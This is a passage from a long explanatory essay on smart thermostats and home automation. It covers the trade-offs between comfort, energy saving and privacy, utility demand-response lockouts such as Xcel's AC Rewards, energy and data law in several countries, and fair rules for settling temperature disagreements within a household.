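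People don't treat all information about their homes this way. In the voice-assistant survey, most respondents would allow the use of data about the weather, indoor temperature and energy use, but not about their habits, their location indoors or the ages of the people at home. Respondents may have been too relaxed about energy use, since detailed meter readings can reveal when someone gets up. As contextual integrity requires, a workable limit has to specify both the information it protects, such as records of who is in which room, and who must not receive it.

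Consent also changes the limit. When people in the survey were uncomfortable with a use of their data, the improvement they chose most often was being asked for consent (48.5% of cases). A resident who lets her daughter see whether she got up this morning is waiving a right she still holds, not making a bad trade, and she can change her mind. But her consent covers only her, so the daughter's app should not also report on a guest who is staying.

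Emergencies are harder because there may be no time to ask. If a smoke alarm goes off at 3 am, firefighters need to know which bedrooms are occupied, and few residents would want that withheld for privacy. A privacy exception for such emergencies can be narrow. The sensors could detect people without storing anything and send a list of occupied rooms to the fire service only while the alarm is sounding. A company could use a general exception for "safety" to justify recording every room all year.

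Griffin's weaker idea, discontinuity, describes the remaining role of a limit better than trumping does. Enough of one value can outweigh any amount of another, but amounts below or beyond that level can be traded. Keeping a frail person's room warm enough to be safe outweighs any energy saving, while the extra warmth from 21 to 22 °C can be traded for one. Keeping bedroom recordings away from strangers may also outweigh any saving, but a household could reasonably share its monthly total of heating hours in exchange for a discount.

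### Designing without an agreed scale

Engineers have to choose a design even if comfort, energy saving and privacy can't be measured on one scale. Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology who wrote *Design for values* (2024), has compared methods for handling value conflicts in design. The most familiar is cost-benefit analysis, which converts every effect into money. It suits a resident deciding whether to precool her own home before an hour when electricity is expensive, because she pays the bill, feels the extra chill and can put a price on that discomfort. It works badly for the nanny's privacy, because other people decide what her loss is worth.

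Scoring each option on each value and combining the scores doesn't avoid the problem. Van de Poel applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to design choices. When there are three or more options and designers can only rank them on each value, no method of combining the rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that adding an option shouldn't change the order of two others. The controller that picked the option closest to an ideal broke that condition when the option of switching off the air conditioner changed its choice.

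A household can avoid the need for a common scale by setting a threshold for each goal. It might require a bedroom temperature of at least 18 °C, a summer bill below $200 and no room-level records outside the home, and accept any plan that meets all three. It may not get the best plan this way, but that matters little if the acceptable plans are on a par. The household still has to decide where to put the thresholds, and a strict limit would reject a plan with a $201 bill even though it is only slightly over.

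Designers can also respecify a value by asking what it is for. If the shades in the window-shade conflict are opened to make the house look occupied, a lamp behind closed shades might serve the same purpose and let the person watching the film keep daylight off her screen. But a maker can also use respecification to define a conflict away without resolving it. For example, a company that redefines privacy as encryption can claim to protect the nanny's privacy even while her employer watches her eat lunch.

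Technical innovation can reduce the conflict between comfort, energy saving and privacy. Better insulation, for example, keeps a bedroom at 21 °C with less energy and no sensors. But it costs money upfront, and a tenant may not be allowed to install it. Some conflicts will also remain, because even a well-insulated house needs cooling in a heatwave.

Makers can sell different products instead of one compromise for everyone. For example, a maker could sell thermostats with and without room sensors, so that buyers who weigh privacy differently would each get what they want. This works best when the buyer is the only person affected, because someone who buys room sensors also chooses them for other people, such as a cleaner or next year's tenant.

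## How makers, utilities, landlords and law set the priorities

Before a resident first uses a thermostat, others have made choices that affect how it balances comfort, savings and privacy. The maker chose the default temperatures and what information leaves the house. The electricity company may have the right to raise the temperature setting on hot afternoons, and a landlord may own the device and control the account. All three benefit from these choices, some of which the resident can reverse much more easily than others.

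### What makers decide

Makers choose the default settings, the modes a resident can switch between and the data a product collects. A resident can change a default in seconds, but she can't select a mode the maker never built or redefine the steps on ecobee's savings slider.

A maker benefits when its default temperature prevents complaints and when it produces savings the maker can advertise. These aims conflict in winter, because a cooler default saves more energy but annoys more people. The choice of default matters most if residents tend not to change it, which researchers have tested in offices and student housing.

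For *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised experiment in an office building of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They changed the default thermostat setting during the heating season and recorded the settings employees chose over six weeks. Lowering the default by 1 °C lowered the chosen setting by 0.38 °C on average. The researchers attributed 65% of that effect, or about 0.25 °C, to the occupants' behaviour.

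A 1 °C cut in the default thermostat setting lowered the settings employees chose more than a 2 °C cut did, possibly because the larger cut made people uncomfortable enough to change the setting. Employees who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment were less affected. The working-paper version reports no difference in pattern between people who shared an office and people who worked alone.

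*Nudgeable, to a degree* (2025) describes a similar experiment in 566 rooms in the University of Delaware's residence halls. The experiment varied the default temperature and how often the thermostat returned to it, and every version affected the settings. A survey afterwards pointed to the effort of repeatedly changing the temperature back, concern for other people's comfort, and ignorance of how the thermostats worked. Some residents kept the default because they didn't believe they could change it.

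In a supplementary winter test, more efficient heating setpoints cut the energy use and running costs of the rooms' heating units by about 28%. Resetting the thermostats to the default every week saved about another 9%. On average, residents felt neutral or slightly positive about the experiment, but that doesn't show that the default suited them. A student would save the same amount of energy whether she liked a cool room or wore a coat indoors because she thought the thermostat was locked.

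These results show that defaults can change behaviour, but the size of the effect may differ in a home. Office workers leave in the evening and don't pay for the heat they use, and students in halls usually pay a flat fee. A homeowner who pays the bill has more reason to learn the controls, which would weaken the default. But her thermostat's default may be hard to find in an app menu and can stay in place for years. A tenant whose rent includes heating is probably the closest match to the Delaware students.

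A resident can reverse a temperature change more easily than a decision to share data. Google's *Rush Hour Rewards Terms and Conditions* require customers to sign up explicitly for the company's demand response service, and allow Google to collect energy use and pricing data from their energy provider with their permission. A resident who agrees lets her thermostat's maker see electricity use beyond heating and cooling. She can later stop sharing new data, but the company will already have had the chance to learn from the old data.

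### A demand response event, from enrolment to override

Utilities gain influence over home thermostats by paying customers to enrol them. Xcel Energy, which supplies electricity in Colorado and several other states, runs a programme called AC Rewards. In Colorado, it offers $100 for enrolling a smart thermostat and $25 for each year in the programme.

The customer enrols online by linking the thermostat and accepting the terms. Google requires participants in Rush Hour Rewards to hold the household's utility account, so one person's agreement can cover everyone who lives there.

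Xcel then calls events on days when it expects very high demand. In summer 2020 it called 15, all on weekdays between 2 pm and 8 pm, and each lasted four or six hours. These figures come from an evaluation by the consultancy Guidehouse, included in *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), a filing by Xcel's Colorado subsidiary, Public Service Company of Colorado.

For two hours before each event, the thermostats cooled the homes more than usual. Xcel Energy then raised the setpoints by 4 °F (2.2 °C). In a home normally kept at 24 °C, the air conditioner would stay off until the temperature reached about 26 °C. The company's *Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers*, found in a regulator's 2019 files, also allow it to switch the compressor off and on, for example at 15-minute intervals.

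During an ordinary event, a resident who gets too hot can turn the temperature back down. In Guidehouse's surveys, 20% of all respondents said they had opted out, compared with 44% of those who knew an event was under way. This implies that fewer than half of respondents knew about the event, assuming that everyone who opted out did. Xcel gave advance notice only through the thermostat's app, and few people remembered seeing it. Most new customers had expected a warning through the app or by email.

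People's reports of discomfort may not be fully reliable. Guidehouse also sent the survey after a day without an event, and nearly half of the 83 respondents still reported a change in comfort. They may have been reacting to the weather or to the question itself. Overall, 90% of customers said they were likely to stay in the programme.

The right to override is limited even on ordinary days. Under the Minnesota terms, Xcel Energy reviews how often customers opt out, and it may change the terms for those who do so frequently or remove them from the program. When a South Dakota regulator asked why the company should pay people who can opt out, Xcel Energy cited this tracking.

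The customer receives the yearly $25 credit after the season. Over 15 events of four to six hours each, that is 28 to 42 cents an hour. If her home were 2.2 °C warmer than she wanted for the whole of each event, she would receive 13 to 19 cents per degree-hour. The real rate would be higher because a house takes time to warm up, and she would also save some electricity. Someone who values a degree-hour of comfort at 40 cents might still find this a poor deal after the $100 is spent.

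### Locked at 79 °F

In August 2026, Kyri Baker of Colorado tried to cool her home to 75 °F (24 °C) so her daughter could fall asleep, but the thermostat would not go below 79 °F (26 °C). According to Big 97.9's *Woman Blocked From Lowering Temperature By Thermostat Due To Grid Stress* (2026), she told a local television station that she was doing her part for the grid and felt penalised for it.

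The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) reported that the thermostat displayed a warning about stress on the regional grid. Baker acknowledged that the programme was voluntary, but she wanted households with infants or elderly people to be able to opt out more easily. The Daily Dot could not independently verify the circumstances.

News outlets disagreed about which programme was responsible. Big 97.9 named Saver's Switch, an older Xcel programme that cycles air conditioners on and off, while KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) named AC Rewards. A locked setpoint fits AC Rewards better because that programme works through the thermostat.

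Xcel Energy promises customers on its AC Rewards enrolment page that they can "opt out of any event, any time". Google told Nest owners in Xcel's programme that they would "always remain in control", but warned that critical events could occur at any hour.

Xcel Energy's Minnesota terms make an exception for mandatory events, which customers cannot leave. Xcel may call one only after a Level 2 alert under the rules of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid. Such an alert means that a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. Colorado's terms may differ in detail, but 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reported in 2022 that Xcel's website warned of rare emergencies in which customers could not override the thermostat. A customer who relied on the enrolment page would have had good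 reason to think they could always override it.

Before the 9NEWS report, Xcel had locked the thermostats of about 22,000 Colorado customers for several hours on a Tuesday in 2022. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reported that this was the first such lockout in the programme's six years. Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning.

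One customer, Tony Talarico, found the thermostat in his partner's home stuck at 78 or 79 °F. He told Denver7 that they could normally override such messages and that he'd had no idea Xcel could lock them out. On social media, others reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C). A thermostat locked at 79 °F should still run the air conditioner in a home that hot, so either the setpoint in those homes was locked higher or the equipment couldn't keep up. The Minnesota terms set no maximum indoor temperature. In 2021, Guidehouse had suggested that Xcel consider a maximum if the programme didn't already have one.

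Some people disputed that they had agreed. Thomas Nunley told Denver7 that he had never signed up for AC Rewards or received any payment, yet Xcel had locked his thermostat. Lisa Bledsoe paid $99 for a repair visit when her home reached 80 °F, but the technician found nothing wrong. She wasn't in AC Rewards, but she had joined Saver's Switch a decade earlier. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, agreed that the company should look for ways to communicate better and said it might call more events if the heat continued.

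### Why utilities want a lock, and what consent can cover

An electricity grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. If demand threatens to exceed supply, the operator may have to cut power to whole neighbourhoods in turn. According to Big 97.9, Xcel describes remote control as a last resort to avoid measures such as these outages. A family that can't cool its home below 26 °C is better off than one with no power, especially if a resident depends on powered medical equipment.

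If each of 22,000 homes used 1.5 kW less, demand would fall by 33 MW. Without that reduction, a utility might have to pay for a power plant that runs only a few hours a year, and its customers would share the cost. Public Service Company of Colorado forecast that its residential demand response would reduce demand by about 32 MW in 2022, with benefits worth 2.09 times the costs. This is the company's own estimate, but it explains why utilities are willing to pay for these reductions.

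Utility programmes don't all pay for the same thing. Austin Energy offers $75 for enrolling a smart thermostat and $30 for each year in the programme (*How Much Can You Earn by Enrolling Your Smart Thermostat*, 2026). Efficiency Works, which covers customers of several municipal utilities in Colorado, offers $50 and then $25 a year, but only to customers who meet its participation requirements (*Flex Thermostat incentives and conditions*, 2026). Those requirements give people a reason to put up with an event even when they could opt out.

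The main objection to locked events is about consent. A resident who signs up in April for $100 can't know whether she will be ill or caring for a newborn on the hottest day of August. Mandatory events are most likely when everyone needs cooling, so the lock can take effect just when an override matters most. Her agreement also binds people who never saw the terms. In Minnesota, Xcel Energy requires customers to make a reasonable attempt to restrict other people's access to the thermostat.

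Leaving a utility's program can cost customers money. In *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019), Xcel Energy told South Dakota's regulator that it would take back the $75 joining credit from anyone who left within 12 months. When Minnesota customers received a free thermostat, Xcel owned it for the first two years, and anyone who left during that time had to pay either for its removal or for the equipment and installation.

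The payment also puts more pressure on poorer households. The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws to Prevent Utility Shutoffs During Extreme Heat* (2026) reports that 42% of American households with children have trouble affording energy. A family behind on its bills will find a $100 credit harder to refuse, and may also have the least insulation. Excluding poorer customers would protect them from lockouts but also deny them the money. Martucci (2026) reports in *Sonoma Clean Power aims for 1,000 no-cost smart thermostats amid VPP push* that a Californian public utility is instead trying to recruit more lower-income customers by offering free devices.

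The objection doesn't rule out locked events. A grid operator can't rely on a reduction that every customer can cancel at 5 pm, and an adult can reasonably sell some control over her own air conditioner if she knows exactly what she is selling. A utility could offer customers a choice between one payment for events they can override and a larger one for events they can't. It could also promise a maximum indoor temperature and let households suspend the lock for a few days without proving that someone is ill.

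Some programmes already let customers override every event. United Power's *Smart Thermostats* lets customers cancel the utility's control by changing the temperature. A utility can also ask customers to adjust their thermostats themselves. In August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked all its Colorado customers to set their thermostats to at least 78 °F between 3 pm and 10 pm, close to the temperature at which Baker's thermostat stopped a year later. Xcel could enforce such a limit only on customers who had volunteered to help.

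### Virtual power plants

A virtual power plant is a network of devices in many homes that an operator coordinates to serve the grid like a power station. The operator may be a utility or an intermediary between utilities and households. *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant* (Martucci, 2026) reported in October that one such intermediary, Renew Home, had become Everyday Electric. Its chief executive, Ben Brown, argues that its network can reduce the need for new power stations and limit costs for all customers, including those who don't take part. *Smart Thermostats Will Soon Come to the Rescue During Heatwaves* (Gearino, 2026) describes a programme in Illinois with a similar purpose.

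Batteries make these networks more useful because they can supply electricity as well as reduce demand, but they also create another conflict for the household. Tesla's terms for a virtual power plant with Xcel in Colorado let the company charge or discharge a customer's battery "at any time and to any level" during an event. Tesla promises to try to respect the customer's preferences, such as how much energy to keep in reserve.

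A promise to make efforts to keep a battery reserve is weaker than a fixed limit. Suppose a household reserves 30% of its battery to run a medical device during an outage. If the operator's software only weighs that reserve against other goals, it could use the reserved power when electricity prices are high enough. The household needs to know whether that can happen, but the app may show the same 30% setting either way.

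An operator also needs to know how each home responds, so it collects data that an ordinary thermostat wouldn't need to share with a utility. The terms of a Colorado Springs Utilities programme cover the customer's identity, bill and energy use, operational data from the device, and whether the customer opted in or out of an event. An opt-out at 4 pm suggests that someone was home and too hot, although a person can also opt out from elsewhere.

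### Landlords and the people who live with their choices

A landlord can choose the heating system, the insulation, the thermostat and sometimes the temperatures it allows. If the rent includes heating, the landlord saves money by keeping the home cooler, while the tenant bears the discomfort. If the tenant pays the bill, the landlord has less reason to install insulation or an efficient heat pump, because most of the saving goes to the tenant. In both cases, a controller that works as its buyer intended can still serve the tenant badly.

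The tenant's power to change this depends partly on who controls the account. For example, a landlord who remains the owner in Apple's Home app can keep the occupancy log running after the tenant moves in. Covering a motion sensor may stop it from collecting data, but the heating could then treat an occupied room as empty.

The Delaware experiment shows that a landlord can influence temperatures without locking the thermostat. Students could change their thermostats, but in some rooms they had to do so again after each reset. If a landlord's system returned every flat to 19 °C each week, tenants could likewise choose a warmer temperature, but they would have to set it again every week.

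Tenants can also miss out on the payments. In Minnesota, Xcel Energy's AC Rewards program excludes people in apartments, condominiums and mobile homes, according to its *Program FAQs*. Elsewhere, a landlord who holds both the utility account and the thermostat account might be able to enrol a rented house and keep the credit. The tenant could leave ordinary events by turning down the temperature, but would receive nothing for taking part.

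New York City limits some of these choices by law. From October to May, landlords must heat homes to at least 68 °F (20 °C) during the day when it is below 55 °F (13 °C) outside, and to at least 62 °F (17 °C) at night. They must meet these minimums even if they use an energy-saving schedule. The city's Tenant Data Privacy Act also requires landlords to get tenants' consent before collecting data through electronic entry systems. It generally allows landlords to learn only a tenant's monthly total electricity use, which can reveal a very high bill but not what time the tenant got up.

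### Health limits in American law

New York's minimum temperatures constrain landlords. Some American states also protect health by restricting when utilities may cut off customers who haven't paid. According to the Network for Public Health Law, electric utilities disconnected customers for unpaid bills 13 million times in 2024, including about 3 million between June and August.

Arizona restricted electricity disconnections after a 72-year-old woman died in 2018, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Her utility had cut off her power during a 107 °F (42 °C) heatwave. The state now bans disconnections during the summer or when forecasts exceed 95 °F (35 °C).

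A ban on disconnection puts health ahead of the utility's interest in collecting a debt, but it doesn't settle how cool a home with electricity should be. A locked thermostat leaves the power on, so the ban alone would not prevent what happened to Baker. It also doesn't help a customer who keeps the air conditioner off because she can't afford to run it.

### Data rights in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers companies that handle personal data from homes. A company may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose, and its default settings must follow the same principle. If it relies on consent, people must be able to withdraw that consent as easily as they gave it. A company may instead rely on other legal grounds, such as a contract with the customer or, in some cases, its own legitimate interests.

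These rules favour privacy once the purpose is fixed, but a maker has much more freedom in choosing the purpose. A thermostat that only has to hold 20 °C doesn't need anyone's location. Location data becomes much easier to justify if the maker sells the thermostat as a device that warms the house before residents return, and GDPR doesn't specify whether that extra comfort is worth the tracking.

GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so it does little to stop one partner from using an app to check when the other came home. A landlord who monitors tenants as part of a business can't rely on that exemption. Tenants' consent is also a weak legal basis for the monitoring if they fear losing the flat, because GDPR requires consent to be freely given.

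The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, lets users of connected products obtain the data their devices generate and have it sent to another company, such as an energy adviser or a rival service. Since 12 September 2026, makers have also had to design new products so that users can reach this data directly, where relevant and technically feasible. The Act includes exceptions for small manufacturers.

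A resident could use these rights to find out how often the heating runs or to switch services without losing years of records. She can't use the Act to have the data sent to companies that EU competition law designates as gatekeepers, which include Apple, Google and Amazon. A maker needs a contract with the user before it can use non-personal data from the device.

The Data Act gives users more control over data without requiring makers to collect less of it. Making a detailed log easier to move can even increase the number of companies that hold it. The Act's definition of a user includes both the product's owner and someone with a temporary contractual right to use it, so a landlord and a tenant may both qualify. If the data is about the tenant, the landlord still needs a legal ground under GDPR to receive it.

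### British rules for car chargers and connected devices

Great Britain has used default settings to shift electricity demand. Since June 2022, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations have required new home chargers to come with preset charging hours outside the weekday peaks (8 am to 11 am and 4 pm to 10 pm). The charger must let owners accept, change or remove these hours when they first use it, and they can override the schedule later.

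The rules also require a random delay of up to ten minutes when charging starts or changes, which reduces the new peak in demand that a cheap tariff can create. Owners can override this delay too. The law therefore gives the grid priority by default but lets owners charge immediately when they need to, for example to drive to hospital at 6 pm.

The regulations don't specify how to balance charging against heating or how much an owner should save. The Energy Act 2023 gives ministers power to regulate other energy-smart appliances, including heating equipment and batteries. A default for heating would be harder to choose than one for car charging, because most cars can wait until midnight to charge and still be ready by morning, while people need heat when they are cold.

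Under other British rules, in force since April 2024, makers of connected consumer products must not use the same easily guessed default password across their products, and they must tell buyers how long they will provide security updates. These rules make it harder for a stranger to get into a home system, but they do not limit what the maker, or another resident with a valid password, can see.

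### Germany's guaranteed minimum power

Germany lets local grid operators limit the power supplied to some household devices, but guarantees a minimum. Under section 14a of the Energy Industry Act, rules in force since January 2024 cover new heat pumps, air conditioners, home batteries and private car chargers that draw more than 4.2 kW. If the local grid is at risk of overload, its operator may temporarily reduce how much grid power such a device draws. The operator must normally leave at least 4.2 kW, and large heating and cooling systems get a higher minimum. The limit doesn't apply to ordinary uses such as lighting and cooking.

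In return, the household pays lower grid charges. The operator also can't refuse or delay connecting a new heat pump or charger for lack of local capacity. Unlike AC Rewards customers, owners of new devices can't simply decline to take part.

The minimum affects devices differently. An 11 kW car charger limited to 4.2 kW delivers 8.4 kWh in two hours instead of 22 kWh, which may still be enough for the next day's commute. A heat pump that turns each unit of electricity into three units of heat can provide 12.6 kW of heat from 4.2 kW of electricity. That would keep many houses warm, but a badly insulated home could still cool down because the law doesn't guarantee a minimum temperature, only a minimum level of power.

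Under this approach, the operator has to know about the device and the load on the local grid, but not who is home or whether they are cold. The approach is also more specific than the AC Rewards terms in Minnesota, which specify when Xcel may lock a thermostat but not how much cooling must remain.

A household with several of these devices can let an energy management system divide a shared power allowance among them. For a typical charger and heat pump, the guaranteed total is 7.56 kW. If the car takes 6 kW, the heat pump gets 1.56 kW, unless solar panels or a battery can supply more. The law leaves that choice to the household, where one person may need the car charged by morning while another wants more heat overnight.

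## How a home system handles residents who disagree

Residents who keep all control of their home's devices can still disagree about how to use them. Suppose three people share a living room in summer. Ana wants it at 21 °C, Ben at 22 °C and Carol at 26 °C. The air conditioner can hold the room at only one temperature, so the home controller needs a rule for combining the three requests.

### Five rules for one thermostat

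The simplest rule is to follow the most recent command. If Carol sets 26 °C and Ana later sets 21 °C, the room goes to 21 °C until someone changes it. This favours whoever is most persistent or has the app open, and it can be dangerous when the commands come from automatic routines. Zaidi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A User-Centric Evaluation of Smart Home Resolution Approaches for Conflicts Between Routines*, describe a home where smoke triggers a routine that unlocks the front door at 8:59 pm. A minute later, the nightly routine locks it again while the resident is trying to get out.

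Under owner priority, the controller follows the settings chosen by the person who holds the main account. This is predictable, but other residents get what they want only if the owner wants it too.

The other three rules use everyone's request. The average of 21, 22 and 26 is 23 °C. The median, the middle value when the requests are in order, is 22 °C. Least misery keeps the largest gap between the chosen temperature and anyone's request as small as possible, which gives 23.5 °C, the midpoint between the lowest and highest requests.

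| Rule | Setting | Ana is off by | Ben is off by | Carol is off by | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner priority (Ana is the owner) | 21 °C | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 23 °C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Median | 22 °C | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Least misery | 23.5 °C | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

Over one hour, each degree between the room temperature and a resident's preferred temperature counts as one degree-hour of discomfort. Setting the room to the median preference gives the lowest total across residents. If the controller squares the differences before adding them, the average preference gives the lowest total instead. An engineer who chooses the discomfort formula may therefore also be choosing how the system settles disagreements between residents.

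### Why exaggeration pays under the average

Carol can get the 26 °C she wants under the average by lying. If she asks for 35 °C, the average of 21, 22 and 35 is 26 °C. Least misery is easier to exploit, because she only has to ask for 31 °C to move the midpoint to 26 °C.

Limiting the range of requests doesn't make people honest. Suppose the thermostat accepts only requests from 16 to 30 °C and sets the room to their average. Carol asks for 30 °C, Ana responds with 16 °C, and Ben has to ask for 20 °C to get the 22 °C he wants, because an honest request would make the room 22.7 °C. None of them can do better by changing their request. The room ends up at the median of the temperatures they want, but all three requests are false.

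Under the median, Carol gains nothing by asking for 35 °C. Her request is already the highest, so raising it leaves Ben's 22 °C in the middle. She can change the result only by asking for less than 22 °C, which would make the room colder. Ana, whose request is the lowest, could only make the room warmer, and Ben already has the temperature he wants.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, call the average "easily manipulated" and describe a well-known result by the economist Hervé Moulin. It applies when each person has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it. If a rule treats everyone alike and small changes in requests never make the result jump, it can stop people from gaining by lying only if it is a generalised median, which is the median of the real requests and some fixed ones called phantoms.

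A household can use phantom requests to build other goals into the vote. If three residents ask for 21, 22 and 26 °C, and the controller adds two phantom requests for 24 °C to save energy, the middle request is 24 °C. The setting stays at 24 °C unless all three residents want to move it in the same direction, and then it moves only as far as the resident's request closest to 24 °C.

Adding fixed "phantom" votes before taking the median can also protect a minority. If two people want 18 °C and one wants 27 °C, the plain median is 18 °C, however uncomfortable that is for the third person. Freeman and colleagues explain that evenly spaced phantoms make the result proportional when everyone wants one extreme or the other. With a permitted range of 18 to 27 °C and phantoms at 21 and 24 °C, the result is 21 °C, a third of the way towards the warmer request. This equals the average of the three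 requests, but unlike with averaging, nobody gains by exaggerating.

When only two residents disagree, there is no single middle request to choose, and averaging the two rewards exaggeration. The system therefore needs a fixed third request, called a phantom, so that it can take the middle of the three. If one resident wants 19 °C and the other wants 22 °C, a phantom at 20 °C makes the result 20 °C. In that case, whoever chose the phantom has decided the outcome, and in practice that may be the thermostat's maker.

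A controller can also take a separate median for each setting, such as temperature and brightness. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) proves that, for three or more people, this method has the best worst-case performance of any rule that treats everyone alike and doesn't reward lying. But the method ignores links between settings, so it could combine Carol's temperature with Ana's fan speed and suit neither of them.

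Some choices, such as which television channel to watch, have no midpoint between residents' requests. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution of IoT Services in Smart Homes* (Chaki and Bouguettaya, 2021) gives the example of three people who each request a different channel. The controller scores every channel from their past viewing. Averaging the scores and applying the "least misery" rule both select a channel nobody requested, because all three people often watch it at that hour. The paper's proposed method combines viewing history with the current requests, and in this example it ranks two of the requested channels highest.

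### When one resident is ill or pays the bill

Using the median treats Carol's four degrees as a matter of taste. If she has a condition that makes cold rooms dangerous, an equal vote is the wrong method, because her health should outweigh Ana and Ben's mild preference for a cooler room. The household can set a minimum of, say, 24 °C when she is in the room and let everyone vote on temperatures above that. They can enter this minimum in the controller without disclosing her diagnosis.

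If Carol's need is real but less serious, the household could give her discomfort more weight, for example by counting each degree three times as much for her as for the others. Least misery then gives 24.75 °C, where Carol's 1.25 degrees from her preferred temperature count the same as Ana's 3.75. But this again rewards exaggeration, since anyone can say that the cold affects them badly. People who live together can usually judge such a claim better than software can.

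If Ana pays the bill, she has a good reason to limit what the household spends, but her payment doesn't make Carol any less cold or hot. A monthly budget would protect Ana's interest while leaving the others a say in how to use the energy. Giving the payer full priority would mean that children, and a partner who does unpaid work at home, never have a say. It also wouldn't save money in this example, because Ana wants the most cooling.

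Fairness also depends on how often the same people disagree. Over three evenings of an hour each, the median leaves Carol 12 degree-hours from her preference, Ana 3 and Ben none. If they take turns choosing, the totals are 9 for Carol, 6 for Ana and 5 for Ben. The average gives Carol and Ana the same totals as taking turns and Ben only 3, but it gives residents a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Taking turns adds two degree-hours to Ben's total, but nobody has a reason to lie when it's their turn. It suits households where the same person would otherwise lose every night, provided that nobody's health is at risk.

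### What people think of automatic solutions

Zaidi and colleagues tested how satisfied people would be with different ways of resolving conflicts between routines. They identified 27 possible strategies and chose ten. In September 2021 they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each person read four of 20 scenarios and rated the possible outcomes from 1 (unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied). The researchers kept 116 of the 197 full responses and discarded the rest because people had answered too fast or given inconsistent personal details.

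People were satisfied or slightly satisfied in 63% of the 3,136 ratings and dissatisfied in 17%. Every strategy's average rating was between 3 and 4. Cancelling the new routine so that the old one could finish scored lowest. Two strategies that gave way to the new routine scored highest, but the differences were mostly too small to show which strategy was best. The top five also included running every command at its scheduled time, which the researchers describe as the usual approach of commercial systems.

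The situation mattered more, and a strategy that people liked in one scenario could do badly in another. In a scenario about a front door, letting the resident in and locking the door five minutes later got 61 positive ratings out of 74, while keeping it locked overnight got 48. Even so, strategy and scenario together explained only about 3% of the variation in ratings in the researchers' statistical model. Careless answers may account for some of the rest, since the researchers had to discard many responses, but people's values also differed.

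Of the 148 explanations that 37 people wrote, about 53% mentioned comfort, 20% personal schedules, 10% work and other responsibilities, 9% safety and 7% saving resources. None mentioned privacy. People's values didn't always predict their choices. Two people who both wanted to protect their morning schedule gave nearly opposite ratings to the same outcomes because their schedules differed. Even if residents ranked comfort, safety and saving resources, a controller would still need each person's schedule for that day.

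Survey respondents imagined living alone, so their answers show how a person would like a machine to resolve conflicts between their own routines. They give little evidence of how Ana would feel when the machine resolves a disagreement in Carol's favor.

### How 21 families in Taiwan settle it

*You Can't Just Automate It* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied real disagreements in 21 Taiwanese families. The researchers visited the families and spoke to 23 parents and 23 children aged 7 to 12. In sessions of about three hours, family members showed them around the home, gave separate interviews, reconstructed an argument about energy and designed a device that might have helped.

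Thrift was the value the families shared most widely. All of them talked about not wasting energy, and 18 parents described thrift as a virtue handed down through generations. Cost was often a minor reason, since many parents found electricity and water cheap. They objected to energy use that benefited nobody, such as an air conditioner running in an empty room.

They agreed much less about which uses were worthwhile. Fifteen parents mentioned 27 °C as the recommended energy-saving setting for an air conditioner, but one father wanted about 22 °C wherever he went. His wife checked on the children before bed and raised the setting to about 26 °C if they were wrapped tightly in their blankets. Another mother had one son who overheated and one who got cold easily. She gave them different blankets and let the son who overheated point a fan at himself, then turned it down and towards the floor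 once he was asleep. This kept both boys comfortable at one temperature, but a system following any of the five rules would not look for such a solution.

Care and safety could justify using more energy. One family left the staircase lights on all night when a grandmother stayed, and twelve parents considered dehumidifiers a necessity in Taiwan's damp climate. Fun was a weaker reason. Fourteen parents thought their children's long showers wasted water, while one boy said he lost track of time because he was so absorbed in singing.

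In one home, the father capped the water heater at 42 °C because he saw no point in heating water only to mix it with cold. In winter his wife raised it to 50 °C, and he turned it back when his shower was too hot. Sometimes she found out only after she had undressed. She eventually gave in and got used to adjusting the heater before each shower. Unlike people sharing a room, they could each have the temperature they wanted by leaving the heater at 50 °C and mixing in cold water, whereas 42 °C suited only him. The higher setting would waste more heat and increase the risk of scalding a child. A controller that averaged their settings would choose 46 °C without accounting for this difference from a shared room.

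### Residents who configure and residents who adjust

Hong and colleagues use Koshy and colleagues' distinction between pilot users, who install devices and set up the routines, and passenger users, who live with the results and know less about the controls or have less access to them. In the Taiwanese families, fathers more often configured the technology, while mothers more often adjusted it when it didn't suit that day's needs.

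Ten fathers used automatic schedules for the air conditioning in their children's bedrooms. In one family, the daughter fell asleep at a different time each night, so her mother waited for her to fall asleep and then started the shut-off timer by hand. When the mother forgot, her husband messaged her the next morning that the air conditioner was still running. He could see the automation as a success with an occasional human error, but it depended on her starting the timer every night.

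Residents who don't manage the system may not know that someone else has made a choice. One father sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife couldn't use the voice assistant to turn on the lights in the morning, and she thought the assistant was broken. In another family, the mother could change the air-conditioning schedule only through her husband's phone. Residents can also have influence without technical skill. One family's Google speaker responded best to the eight-year-old son and worst to his mother, so she asked him to repeat her commands.

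The researchers want family systems to keep programmed preferences open to challenge. They argue that one person's preference, once programmed, can look like a household decision and last as long as one. They want technology to leave room for families to practise and teach the values they share, such as thrift. Comfort, safety and enjoyment are different because family members have legitimate claims that no setting can satisfy permanently. The researchers suggest that a rule should show whose comfort it serves, that an override should show who made it and why, and that defaults should expire unless the family reconfirms them.

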